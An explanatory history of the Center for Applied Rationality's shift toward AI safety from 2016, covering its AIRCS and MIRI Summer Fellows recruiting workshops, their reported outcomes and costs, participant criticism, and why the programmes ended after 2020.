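# The Center for Applied Rationality and AI safety, 2017 to 2025

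## Why did a rationality training organisation turn to AI safety in 2016?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small Californian nonprofit that teaches thinking skills at residential workshops. Its staff use "rationality" to mean both forming accurate beliefs and acting in ways that serve one's goals. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission* page. Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon replaced her, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry.

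CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the risk advanced AI poses to humanity. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, began running short rationality camps in 2011. In 2012 CFAR took over the teaching, while MIRI kept the AI research.

### What CFAR teaches

The standard product is the mainline workshop, a paid four-and-a-half-day course open to applicants from any field. Participants live at the venue with the instructors. A typical class introduces one technique, which participants then try on a problem from their own lives, such as a stalled thesis or a decision about whether to leave a job.

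Most of the techniques are modest. In trigger-action planning, a participant picks a specific cue and ties a small action to it ("when I sit down at my desk, I open the draft before my email"), then rehearses the pair until the cue brings the action to mind. In another exercise, which CFAR calls Murphyjitsu, the participant imagines that some months have passed and their plan has failed, and notices how surprising that feels. If it isn't very surprising, they ask what probably went wrong, fix the plan and repeat the exercise until failure would come as a shock.

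Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. A crux is a fact that would change one person's mind about the question in dispute. A double crux is a statement the two disagree about, such that whoever turned out to be wrong about it would also switch sides on the original question.

Suppose Priya wants her town to close its high street to cars and Tom doesn't. Each looks for what would change their own mind. Tom finds that he mainly expects the shops to lose customers, and that he would drop his opposition if he learned they wouldn't. Priya finds that she would give up the scheme if it emptied the shops. The effect on the shops is therefore their double crux, and they can check it by looking at takings in towns that have tried a closure. The search can also be useful when it fails. Tom may discover that he would oppose the closure even if trade doubled, because he likes driving,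 which would show that his opposition never depended on the shops.

CFAR's exercises work the same way on a marriage, a startup or a research agenda. The organisation could therefore plausibly present itself as cause-neutral, teaching people to think well without steering them towards any particular problem.

### The argument of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 that changed, or appeared to. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, a post on the community blog LessWrong, announced that CFAR would aim its teaching at people working on existential risk, the risk that humanity loses its future altogether, and on AI safety in particular. AI safety here means work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

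1. If anyone ever builds general artificial intelligence, it will be an enormously big deal, and CFAR cares a great deal about humanity ending up with a stable, positive future. Salamon took the picture of AI from Nick Bostrom’s book *Superintelligence* and did not argue for it afresh.
2. Nobody has the problem in hand. CFAR had looked for some ultra-competent group working behind the scenes and had not found one.
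3. Making AI safe is a research problem, and no one yet holds opinions that others could simply copy to solve it. More people endorsing "AI safety" would therefore help less than better "collective epistemology", that is, better ways of finding out what is true, alone and together.
4. CFAR should therefore try to improve the thinking of the fairly small number of people who work on these risks, and the habits and social ties that let them think together.

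Salamon called this "Brier-boosting", which means spreading the general skill of getting things right, whatever opinions people then reach. She contrasted it with "signal-boosting", which is what most campaigns do when they try to get more people to hold their current opinions. She admitted that CFAR's staff were tempted to signal-boost because, like everyone else, they thought their own opinions were right.

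The name comes from the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 50% to an event that then happened scores 0.25, and someone who gave 40% scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score literally means forecasting worse, as the commenter Jonah Sinick pointed out below the post, though Salamon clearly meant forecasting better. Sinick also noted that the score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave a 1% chance to an event that then happened from one who gave it one in a million, and he preferred a logarithmic rule.

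Salamon named three groups CFAR had in mind. The first was graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about AI safety and wanted to think better. The second was students and others around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, who were choosing careers. The third was "rationality geeks", who wanted to understand how thinking works when it works, even on a subject as confusing as AI safety. Salamon suspected that spending on these people would improve humanity's odds of survival the most per dollar, and she added that this was partly because of CFAR itself.

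The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that poor reasoning is what holds AI safety back, and on the unstated claim that a CFAR workshop can help. Salamon offered little evidence for either, and she later came to doubt the strategy herself. Readers soon questioned the argument, and one asked whether the people most likely to affect AI safety, who would know a great deal about AI, really lacked rationality. A defender answered that learning a technical field mostly takes raw intelligence and a certain kind of curiosity, and that plenty of very intelligent people rarely examine their own thinking. An AI researcher might, for instance, dismiss the danger because admitting it would mean that their own work was dangerous. The sceptic replied that safety researchers could be biased in the opposite direction, because one who stopped believing in the danger would be a nobody working on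 a non-problem.

There was little evidence that the workshops worked. Salamon had apparently described many follow-up conversations in which former participants told CFAR about something they had done since the workshop, but said they weren't sure the workshop had anything to do with it. She found the pattern convincing. An outsider can conclude little from it, since people who pay for a course on improving their lives are likely to change something afterwards anyway.

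Supporters had a better example in the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had both attended CFAR workshops before helping to found it, and its volunteers included CFAR alumni. The institute then held a conference in Puerto Rico that, by these commenters' account, helped lead to Elon Musk's pledge of $10 million to AI safety. In January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk, covering MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the discussion site Arbital, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The Future of Life case counts in CFAR's favour, but capable people meeting through CFAR and then working together would explain it at least as well as Salamon's theory does, and it doesn't show whether those people also reasoned better.

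### The dispute over cause neutrality

Some objectors agreed with Salamon about AI. Her follow-up, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), begins with people who had told her that AI safety was incredibly important and that CFAR should therefore stay neutral, because an explicit focus would put off the varied participants it could otherwise bring in.

A sympathetic commenter under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* also worried that people around CFAR already felt some pressure to accept the community's view that AI safety matters, and that making AI safety CFAR's declared aim would add to it. If the shortage was of good reasoning, as Salamon said, then nudging participants towards a conclusion would damage the reasoning CFAR was meant to supply.

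A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of the 2011 camps, pushed this further in the discussion of Salamon's follow-up. The lawyer argued that staff who spent their working hours and most of their social lives among people who put AI risk first would be tempted to find and teach only the methods of reasoning that led to concern about AI risk. They would also miss what people who thought differently might have taught them. The lawyer added that it was very hard to say how CFAR would find out if it was failing to reduce AI risk, whereas people working on global warming, and any layperson, can look up the average temperature. The lawyer was happy for about half of CFAR's seminars to go to AI researchers, but thought that going from half to all of them would probably make AI risk worse.

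Salamon answered with promises about how CFAR would treat participants. Instructors would share the information participants would want from their own point of view, even if CFAR thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusion. They would introduce participants to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint. CFAR would do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known", which rules out persuasion that depends on the other person not noticing it. She would not promise to divide CFAR's attention evenly among all uses of rationality, because the organisation was too small to do that without doing everything badly.

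These are good rules, stricter than most teachers set themselves, and they deal well with the fear of indoctrination. They do much less about the lawyer's complaint, because an instructor can be scrupulously fair to every participant and still develop a lopsided set of techniques if CFAR chose the participants for their interest in one problem.

One of the plan's defenders saw that selection as a benefit. They argued that people at a workshop can make plans that depend on one another if everyone knows that everyone else is committed to AI safety, and that CFAR would undermine this by staying publicly neutral. This is a fair argument for building a team, but it is quite different from Salamon's argument about accuracy.

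Other readers worried about CFAR's name. One participant who had enjoyed its May workshop wrote that they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be", given that the two shared staff and office space. They were very sceptical of much of MIRI's AI work and found AI safety socially embarrassing. When they mentioned rationalists, the reaction they most feared was "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who failed to help create it.

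Some donors left. The lawyer expected to stop a modest yearly gift. Another donor refused to give "even 1 cent" more and offered to give a neutral replacement more than they had ever given CFAR. At least one reader said they would keep giving. These sums look small compared with CFAR's institutional funding. By June 2022 it had received over $3.5 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone, according to the EA Forum.

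The remaining option was to have two organisations. The commenter who had worried about pressure on participants suggested that a new body take on reasoning for AI safety while CFAR carried on as before and kept its name, which was more useful to a neutral teacher. Open Philanthropy had set a precedent by splitting off from the charity evaluator GiveWell without changing GiveWell's direction. Salamon found the idea interesting but guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good standalone rationality organisation in CFAR's place. The commenter thought the resources might be borderline then but would be sufficient within a few years. Salamon could offer Convergence, a small project that Galef was about to start under CFAR. It would host double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia, and would take no position on AI.

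### How much of this was new

CFAR turned to AI safety less than the title of Salamon's post suggested. She had written that CFAR cared "a lot" about AI safety, which is much weaker than saying it mattered most. The title is easy to misread as "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and one reader admitted doing so until somebody pointed out the mistake. An addendum in which Salamon called AI safety CFAR's explicit aim didn't help, and she deleted it after a commenter objected to the framing. In the discussion of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, readers also complained that the statement was full of jargon, and one pointed out that it used "existential risk" and "AI safety" without defining them.

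AI had been part of CFAR's plan for years. Salamon wrote that the organisation had chosen its work at least partly with the problem in mind since before newspapers and presidents took it up. In a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, she conceded that Smith and Galef had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, and that she had "goofed this up" with them. She blamed poor planning rather than any scheme. One commenter suspected that AI had been the goal all along, and the donor who now refused to give anything had been holding back for years because they already doubted CFAR's neutrality.

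CFAR had worked with MIRI on the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a residential course on alignment research, since 2015. In 2016 it held a one-off workshop for people in machine learning, called "CFAR for ML Researchers", and it had also run a "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy". A reader of the mission statement was already asking what had come of these programmes. So the announcement mostly made public and official a priority that some of the staff had held from the start. It still mattered because it told donors and applicants what they were supporting and gave CFAR a reason to prefer one applicant over another.

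When a reader asked whether CFAR was dropping courses for the general educated public, Salamon replied that the mainline workshops would continue, "at least for now", with less direct focus but probably about as much development time as before. She thought an independent community of people doing varied things kept the art of rationality honest. CFAR also needed the workshop fees, which still covered part of its operating budget. Three years later it was still running the workshops, and its website now carried the motto *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*.

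## How did the workshops with MIRI recruit AI safety researchers, and did they work?

In February 2018, fourteen months after Salamon's announcement, CFAR and MIRI ran the first workshop in a series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). MIRI had said at the end of 2017 that it wanted to add around ten research staff within two years. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, it wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS (MIRI, 2019).

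The series went beyond the 2016 plan. Salamon had mostly talked about improving the thinking of people who already cared about AI safety, but the AIRCS organizers also invited programmers with no previous interest in it. They hoped some would go on to technical alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

### From application to workshop

MIRI especially sought functional programmers, who build software from functions that, like those in mathematics, always give the same output for the same input. Much of MIRI's own work was in Haskell, a functional language. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who had joined MIRI, helped find candidates and attended eight or ten of the workshops. MIRI also thought functional programmers had a style of thinking suited to AI risk, according to *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, its web page for the series.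 Mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills could also get in.

For MIRI job applicants, the workshop came in the middle of the hiring process. The logician Arthur Milchior applied in 2019, after Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, wrote on Facebook that all software engineers who were effective altruists should consider applying. Milchior took an online programming quiz, which he found extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, one about his background and one with technical questions and a short exercise. MIRI invited him to AIRCS and set him a two-day programming task, which paid more for two hours of work than a day's pay at the French PhD rate.

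Attendance was free, and MIRI flew participants in from anywhere in the world. They travelled together from Berkeley to Bodega Bay, two hours away, where CFAR owned a former bed-and-breakfast near the ocean. Salamon said the group was usually about 15 people, while Milchior remembered about 20.

The curriculum was roughly half rationality and half alignment, according to an end-of-year update (CFAR, 2019). Staff taught most classes to small groups and repeated them during the day. Participants learned double crux and other CFAR techniques and practised them on AI problems or personal ones. They also did a lot of Circling, a group conversation exercise in which people describe what they feel and notice in the moment.

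The alignment half covered forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie, and possible lines of research. Some of these came from outside MIRI, such as alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that a person working with AI assistants should train the next, more capable assistant.

In one session Shlegeris compared the computation done by living brains with what machines can do. On that comparison, supercomputers would soon be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. He then asked the group what was wrong with the argument, which is a good way both to teach and to find out how somebody thinks.

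There were probably about 17 workshops in total, though counts differ slightly. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists eight in 2018, and MIRI counted eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. CFAR's *December Newsletter* reports one more in early 2020, before CFAR cancelled its in-person events. Salamon put the number at about nine a year. One announcement said AIRCS ran about once every two months, which seems too low unless it excluded the alumni workshops where earlier participants went deeper. Sources describe the workshops as lasting four or five days, and Milchior's lasted four days and five nights.

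### The summer programme

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was older, longer and more mathematical. In August 2019 it brought 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers to Bodega Bay for 14 days (CFAR, 2019). An earlier edition, called the AI Summer Fellows Program, lasted 18 days and was free (*AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*).

MSFP fellows spent several days attempting alignment research, while AIRCS offered a brief introduction to it. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* (2019) described a programme in which fellows would work on open questions with MIRI staff, after an overview of CFAR's techniques and MIRI's view of the problem. The programme particularly suited people interested in embedded agency, MIRI's name for the puzzles that arise when a reasoner is part of the world it is reasoning about. Fellows also practised writing up half-formed research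 ideas as blog posts, some of which appeared on LessWrong.

CFAR and MIRI had some reason to think a residential course could find researchers. When Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to CFAR, it had doubts about the organisation's management and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the first MSFP in 2015, which it understood to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. AIRCS was a similar program for computer scientists, but shorter and held much more often.

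### Who paid

MIRI covered the direct costs of the joint programmes and provided researchers to teach at them. In December 2019, CFAR expected about $215,000 in reimbursements from MIRI for AIRCS and MSFP, according to CFAR's financial overview. CFAR mainly contributed its staff and venue, which it paid for out of general income.

Most of that income came from funders worried about humanity's long-term survival. CFAR took in about $2.2 million in 2018, half of it from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, whose support included $800,000 for the down payment on the Bodega Bay house. In 2019, CFAR had received about $1.5 million by the start of December, 84% from grants and 16% from workshops. The grants came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley initiative, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and an anonymous charitable fund.

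The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant list includes an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR. CFAR was short of money because it had skipped its 2018 fundraiser, after a controversy over how it handled harassment allegations against a member of its community.

With this mix of income, CFAR could hardly have returned to strict cause neutrality even if it had wanted to. But the AI safety money wasn't secure. Open Philanthropy, which had given about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019, recommended a final $375,000 for 2020 and decided not to continue its general support after that.

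### What CFAR reported

CFAR gave its results for 2018 and 2019 in the December update:

- AIRCS had taken about a third of staff time. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output.
- Twelve AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. As far as CFAR could tell, the workshop had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these outcomes.
- MIRI had hired six graduates. Others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the research organisation Ought and OpenAI's alignment team.
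- CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops had played a non-trivial role in at least 15 of their careers.

CFAR promised more detail on the AIRCS estimates in a document called *2019 Impact Data*. In the update itself, CFAR did not explain what counted as "non-trivial", and the estimates depend heavily on that definition.

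A rough estimate of the success rate is still possible. Sixteen workshops had taken place by the end of 2019. With 15 participants at each, there would have been 240 places, but the groups may have been larger, and some people attended more than once. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Different people | Took a safety job or internship (12) | AIRCS played a causal role (9) |
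|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per workshop, nobody returned | 240 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 20 per workshop, nobody returned | 320 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 15 per workshop, a quarter of places went to returners | 180 | 6.7% | 5.0% |

About one participant in twenty went on to a safety job or internship. The eventual share may have been higher, because people who attended in late 2019 had not yet had time to change careers, and CFAR said that earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to have an effect. However, three of the twelve people who took these positions, two of them interns, had already left and were not working as alignment researchers.

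Even a one-in-twenty rate from all-expenses-paid trips to California could matter because the field was tiny. Five of its main employers had only 66 researchers between them, so even nine extra people would be a lot.

The cost looks reasonable too, on a very rough calculation. CFAR spent about $2.6 million in 2018, about 40% of it on buying and renovating the venue, and $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019. Excluding the 2018 venue costs, and assuming spending continued at the same rate through December 2019, the two-year total is about $3.2 million. AIRCS took a third of staff time, and a third of that total is about $1.1 million, or $120,000 for each of the nine outcomes. This leaves out the MIRI researchers' time, and it could be too high or too low depending on how MIRI's reimbursements were counted. For comparison, MIRI expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020 with a research team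 of 20, or $340,000 per researcher.

### Did the workshops cause it?

These calculations rely on CFAR's figure of nine, which an earlier report gives some reason to treat with caution. In August 2019, CFAR said that eight AIRCS alumni had new full-time jobs in AI safety and that roughly half of them credited the workshop with a substantial role. Four months later the share was three quarters, but CFAR had loosened the standard from a "substantial" role to a "non-trivial" one and was also counting internships. Nine may be right under the looser standard, but the August figures suggest about four full-time jobs under the stricter one.

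The selection process makes the problem worse, because the twelve would include someone who applied to MIRI, did well in the interviews, went to AIRCS and got the job, even if MIRI would have hired them after ordinary interviews alone. MIRI's research team had grown by eight in two years, with a ninth person due in February 2020. If the six AIRCS graduates were all part of that growth, they made up most of it, but a high share was to be expected because MIRI had chosen to send its candidates through AIRCS.

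The 38 researchers out of 66 are even weaker evidence, since some of them could have attended because they were already in the field. MIRI's own team, which worked alongside CFAR, may have made up nearly a third of the 66. CFAR held a workshop specifically for MIRI researchers in November 2017 and later ran one at the Future of Humanity Institute. CFAR itself claimed a causal role in only some of these careers, 15 or more. That figure covers its workshops generally, so it can't simply be added to the nine from AIRCS.

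An earlier survey had a similar result. In its impact report, CFAR (2017) found that 32% of participants who were involved with effective altruism or the rationality community before their workshop had increased the good they expected to do, compared with 14% of other participants. The workshops may have worked better on people who already knew the ideas, but it's at least as likely that many of those people would have made the same change without a workshop.

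CFAR acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened if a participant had never encountered CFAR. It would help to compare participants with similar people who didn't attend, such as applicants who passed the technical interview but couldn't make the dates. Even a small comparison group would provide better evidence than asking alumni how much the workshop had mattered.

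The update also gives a rough guess that effects other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk and useful friendships, made up about half of CFAR's total impact. CFAR had less evidence of these effects, even though better reasoning was the point of Salamon's 2016 argument. The figures show that CFAR worked as a recruiter, but not whether its recruits reasoned better than they would have otherwise.

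The value of this recruiting depends on the work the recruits went on to do. CFAR said that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that readers who thought little of MIRI's research should lower their estimate of CFAR. Outsiders would have struggled to judge that research in 2019 because MIRI wasn't publishing most of it. Its executive director, Nate Soares, reported steady progress but said that it had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. Someone who trusted MIRI's judgement could reasonably call AIRCS a success, but without that trust, the case for it rests on the smaller number of graduates who went elsewhere.

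### A workshop that was also a job interview

Milchior published a long review of AIRCS after MIRI had turned him down, and he warned readers that the rejection had probably affected what he wrote. To its credit, MIRI linked to the review and the staff's replies in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Milchior enjoyed much of the workshop. The conversations about mathematics and programming were often more technical than the classes, and he thought the staff took good care of people who found AI risk frightening. His difficulty was that MIRI was using the workshop to decide whether to hire him.

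Participants need a real problem to apply CFAR's techniques to, and one of Milchior's biggest was that he had no salary. The instructor helping him with it might later have a say in whether he got one. As he understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in the circles, in front of people who were considering him for an internship. On the last day, staff asked everyone for feedback on the workshop, so he had to evaluate part of his own selection process before he knew whether he would get the internship.

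This affected the discussion in the session on computing power. CFAR wanted people to reason better together about AI, and Milchior, a trained logician, was asked for an objection. He offered a fairly mild one, that a simulation would need the creatures' environments as well as their brains. He had a more serious objection, which was that the comparison made no sense. He had taught programming and knew that programs don't work by default, so having enough processors to simulate evolution doesn't give anyone a working simulation. He kept this to himself, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because he doubted it would help his chances.

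During a trip to the beach, Milchior told the recruiter how awkward he found all this. By his account, the recruiter could see why Circling might be a problem but said there was nothing they could do. Milchior suggested warning job applicants in advance. He added that knowing MIRI's answer would solve his problem, then quickly said he wasn't asking for it. He later admitted that this denial was dishonest. About half a week after the workshop, MIRI told him it had decided not to go ahead.

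Shlegeris replied almost immediately. He confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter and thought this was reasonable. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately, but thought inviting him was worth the risk because he was a smart programmer. Shlegeris disputed several details, including the description of Circling as "being asked to be as honest as possible", and believed he had warned applicants that the workshop could be awkward. He largely conceded the main complaint, writing, "This is indeed awkward and I wish I knew how to do it better."

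He also said that he was unusually transparent with applicants. Milchior replied that he would have liked to hear about that guess before the workshop. That seems right to me, because an applicant who knows he is unlikely to succeed can stop worrying about every remark and enjoy the trip.

Salamon stressed that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI. She was also happy if people came back several times over the years, joined another organisation, or discovered that AI safety didn't suit them. She said staff kept making small changes in response to feedback, and wondered whether they would eventually find a better format. She added that job applications are perhaps always a bit awkward.

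Milchior conceded that he had misremembered or misunderstood several things people said. Another commenter suspected that the situation had bothered him more than it bothered most people, but nobody disputed the basic arrangement he described.

In 2025 someone who had worked on the workshops confirmed this in a comment on CFAR's announcement that it was restarting. They recalled that Circling had made up about a quarter of the content, and called AIRCS part of an extended interview process. Staff would spend days in deep personal conversation with someone, trying to help, and then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the person hadn't made the cut, which could feel callous. Milchior had assumed that no one at the workshop was giving him that kind of attention.

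The same person thought staff had discussed the tension openly and handled it well on the whole, and knew of no case of staff exploiting or mistreating a participant. Most participants had a good experience, and the unhappy ones mostly felt they had wasted their time. Salamon wrote in the same discussion that when she had recruiting in mind, she had generally told the participant. But Duncan Sabien, a former colleague, was much more critical of some CFAR staff's motives.

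I would give this recollection a fair amount of weight on how the workshops ran, but less on whether they hurt anyone. Rejected applicants who hope to try again, or to work elsewhere in a small field, have little reason to complain to the people who rejected them. The former staff member did invite anyone who knew of mistreatment to say so.

They also remembered the recruiting purpose as "extremely explicit" and stated on the website. MIRI was open about it in its 2019 fundraiser. The 2023 version of its web page for the series describes a gathering place for discussion and has nothing about jobs, though an earlier version may have been clearer. MIRI could have told applicants roughly what their chances were before they flew out. It could also have kept whoever led the Circling out of the hiring discussion, which would have been harder with such a small team but would have addressed Milchior's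 complaint more directly.

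## Why did the workshops stop in 2020, and what did CFAR's president conclude?

In its December 2019 update, CFAR expected to run much the same mix of workshops in 2020 as in the two previous years, and to keep recruiting for MIRI. It had enough money for about 12 months, counting grants it had yet to receive. But its long-term institutional funding was uncertain, and its staff was considerably smaller than in 2017 and 2018.

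The staff were also tired. Thirteen long-term employees had left since CFAR began, and five gave burnout as a substantial part of the reason. Staff typically spent a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour. One reader suggested hiring more people for logistics. A former employee replied that logistics had little to do with the burnout. This employee had taken over from somebody who burnt out, and had then left "fairly burnt" too.

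CFAR was considering three-month sprints with a month off between them. It also wanted an outside advisory board and another person to gather data, because it often couldn't tell how its workshops changed people. Many participants reported that a workshop had made them comfortable with the idea of working on alignment, but staff didn't know which part had done it, so they didn't know what to improve. CFAR had also reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies after admitting that it had mishandled a case in 2018.

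### Why the workshops didn't come back

CFAR had run two workshops in 2020 before it cancelled its in-person events for the rest of the year at the beginning of March. The cancelled events included one due to start within a week, which would have been a kind of final exam for its trainee instructors. The staff took a "workshop sabbatical", which they had wanted for a while, and returned around September to run smaller experiments, such as coaching alumni for $40 an hour.

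COVID is enough to explain why the workshops stopped in 2020, but not why AIRCS didn't resume once people could travel again. That had more to do with MIRI. In 2017 MIRI had begun looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, ones that didn't build on the methods behind modern machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether to blame the theory, the team's execution or the difficulty of the subject, but he thought the project was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

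MIRI scaled the work back and looked for other approaches, and some of the staff left. MIRI no longer needed the people AIRCS was finding, but it wasn't short of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its own forecast, and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to hire for programmes it had since discontinued. In October 2021, Salamon confirmed that this, "not just COVID", was the main reason AIRCS hadn't returned after the vaccines. She was still interested in running something similar if another group would help with the costs or the teaching. As of 2023, MIRI wasn't actively planning more AIRCS workshops.

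It is harder to explain why the mainline workshops stopped, because they never depended on MIRI's hiring. Money was probably part of it. Salamon recalled in CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post that most donors had given because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in other ways. Without the recruiting, CFAR had much less to offer them. Salamon also changed her mind in 2020 about what kinds of organisation had any chance of making things better, though she found the change hard to put into words. By mid-2022 she would probably have helped somebody else organise a mainline workshop, but she didn't have "the fire" to start one herself.

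### What was left

CFAR adopted an arrangement it called "platform CFAR", in which staff and trained instructors who badly wanted to do a project could use its money, its venue and perhaps some of their colleagues' time. CFAR called this drive "telos", Greek for purpose. A "telos committee" checked that the person really had it and then tried to keep out of the way. CFAR stopped any activity that nobody had telos for, even a tradition like the mainline workshop. The four core staff worked part-time for hourly pay, so that nobody would feel obliged to invent CFAR-like things to do.

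One commenter doubted that this was a good way to choose projects, since a lot of valuable work is boring and the people doing it often feel burnt out. That is a reasonable worry about a charity trying to get the most from its money, but it has less force for a handful of people who were no longer sure what their organisation was for.

A former employee who had quit at the start of 2021 was harsher, writing that people who wanted to learn to teach rationality should do it somewhere else because CFAR was "unusually likely to be bad for you".

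### The dispute of October 2021

Salamon's explanation of what had happened to AIRCS came during an argument about more serious matters. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, had published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) after Zoe Curzi described her bad experiences at Leverage Research, another organisation in the same Bay Area circles. Taylor wrote that fear had largely kept her from speaking publicly before. She was also responding to a claim that excellent norms in established rationalist communities prevented such experiences. She drew parallels between Leverage and the world around MIRI and CFAR, including harm to people's mental health. She had thought CFAR "pretty corrupt" in 2017, and had tried to split off another group after her attempts to communicate with CFAR failed.

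Several people from the two organisations replied, and on the whole they didn't dismiss her. One, writing from her former employer's side, thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. Another, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, recognised little of what she described but added that this didn't make her account false. A former head of the mainline workshops found the post partly surprising and partly believable. He questioned a count that included anyone who had "worked in some capacity" with the two organisations, because CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time and the phrase could cover 500 people.

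Others objected mainly to the comparison with Leverage. One commenter argued that anyone who acknowledged the similarities should also state clearly that Leverage had been substantially worse, or readers would be wrongly alarmed. Salamon had agreed that Leverage was broadly worse on the five points she had discussed, out of many. These accounts don't contradict each other much, since staff in different jobs and years could easily have had very different experiences. Taylor left MIRI before AIRCS began, so her time there is little evidence of what those workshops were like.

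A commenter described CFAR as about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. A reader asked how that fitted with claims that the two organisations were completely different. A former staff member explained that most of CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018 had not been a route into MIRI, although it ran MSFP and watched for promising people at its ordinary workshops. AIRCS had then grown into one of CFAR's two or three most important activities.

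The reader accepted this but still thought it was misleading, probably unintentionally, to say that the description wasn't true in October 2021. That criticism seems fair, because CFAR had hardly run anything since early 2020, and people were asking what it had been doing when it was active.

### Why CFAR didn't get farther

Salamon published three essays in 2022 that bear on what had gone wrong. In the most direct, *Comment reply*, she asked why CFAR hadn't got farther with an art of rationality that really helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. She called her answers guesswork.

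One answer was that good mental habits are very hard to tell from bad ones. CFAR's president had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, so as not to be like an angry parent, and had only cut themselves off from their anger. Such mistakes are hard to undo because people have to judge the change with the mind they have just altered. Mixed motives make the problem worse, because participants want the group to think well of them and instructors want influence, which gives both a reason to believe that a technique works.

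Testing the techniques on outside problems might have corrected for this, but CFAR mostly kept a class because the staff found it convincing, the students liked it, and the staff liked how the students changed. Checking whether a class helped anyone do better science, for example, was slow and won an instructor little admiration. The participants' own goals were often a poor test too, because someone who wants to advance at work can often feel they are making progress by getting better at persuading other people, or themselves, without understanding the world any better.

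Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep CFAR honest. Research provided some useful feedback. For example, a technique called Focusing gained standing at CFAR partly because it had helped researchers make progress. But it took far too long to find out whether a class was making AI safer. CFAR could see much sooner whether participants were considering careers in AI safety or seemed likely to defer to MIRI, and Salamon came to favour the techniques that had those effects.

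Her main example is "internal double crux", which adapts double crux for a person who disagrees with themselves. In a 90-minute exercise, participants had an internal dialogue about whether AI risk was real, trying to reconcile their abstract beliefs with what they actually expected to happen. Salamon had based the technique partly on what she and other mathematical people do when they accept a proof but can't yet see why the theorem has to be true. She featured it prominently at AIRCS and MSFP, in significant part because it seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

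Salamon later suspected that the technique often helped people argue themselves out of correct doubts. A man she calls Bob had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out, went back to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. Bob might have gone back anyway, but Salamon had several similar stories. One commenter remembered CFAR teaching the technique with explicit warnings against letting one side overpower the other. Both memories could be accurate, because a warning won't necessarily stop people who already know which side they want to win.

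She also admitted that she had tried to make AIRCS impressive. MIRI couldn't discuss its unpublished research, so she wanted participants to judge it by how well the staff seemed to think. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about her own views when they might look stupid or when they differed from MIRI's and were probably wrong. In 2016 she had promised that CFAR would not use methods that worked less well once people understood them, but this was such a method. A lawyer had warned her that year that CFAR would end up teaching whatever led people to worry about AI, and the warning turned out to be largely right.

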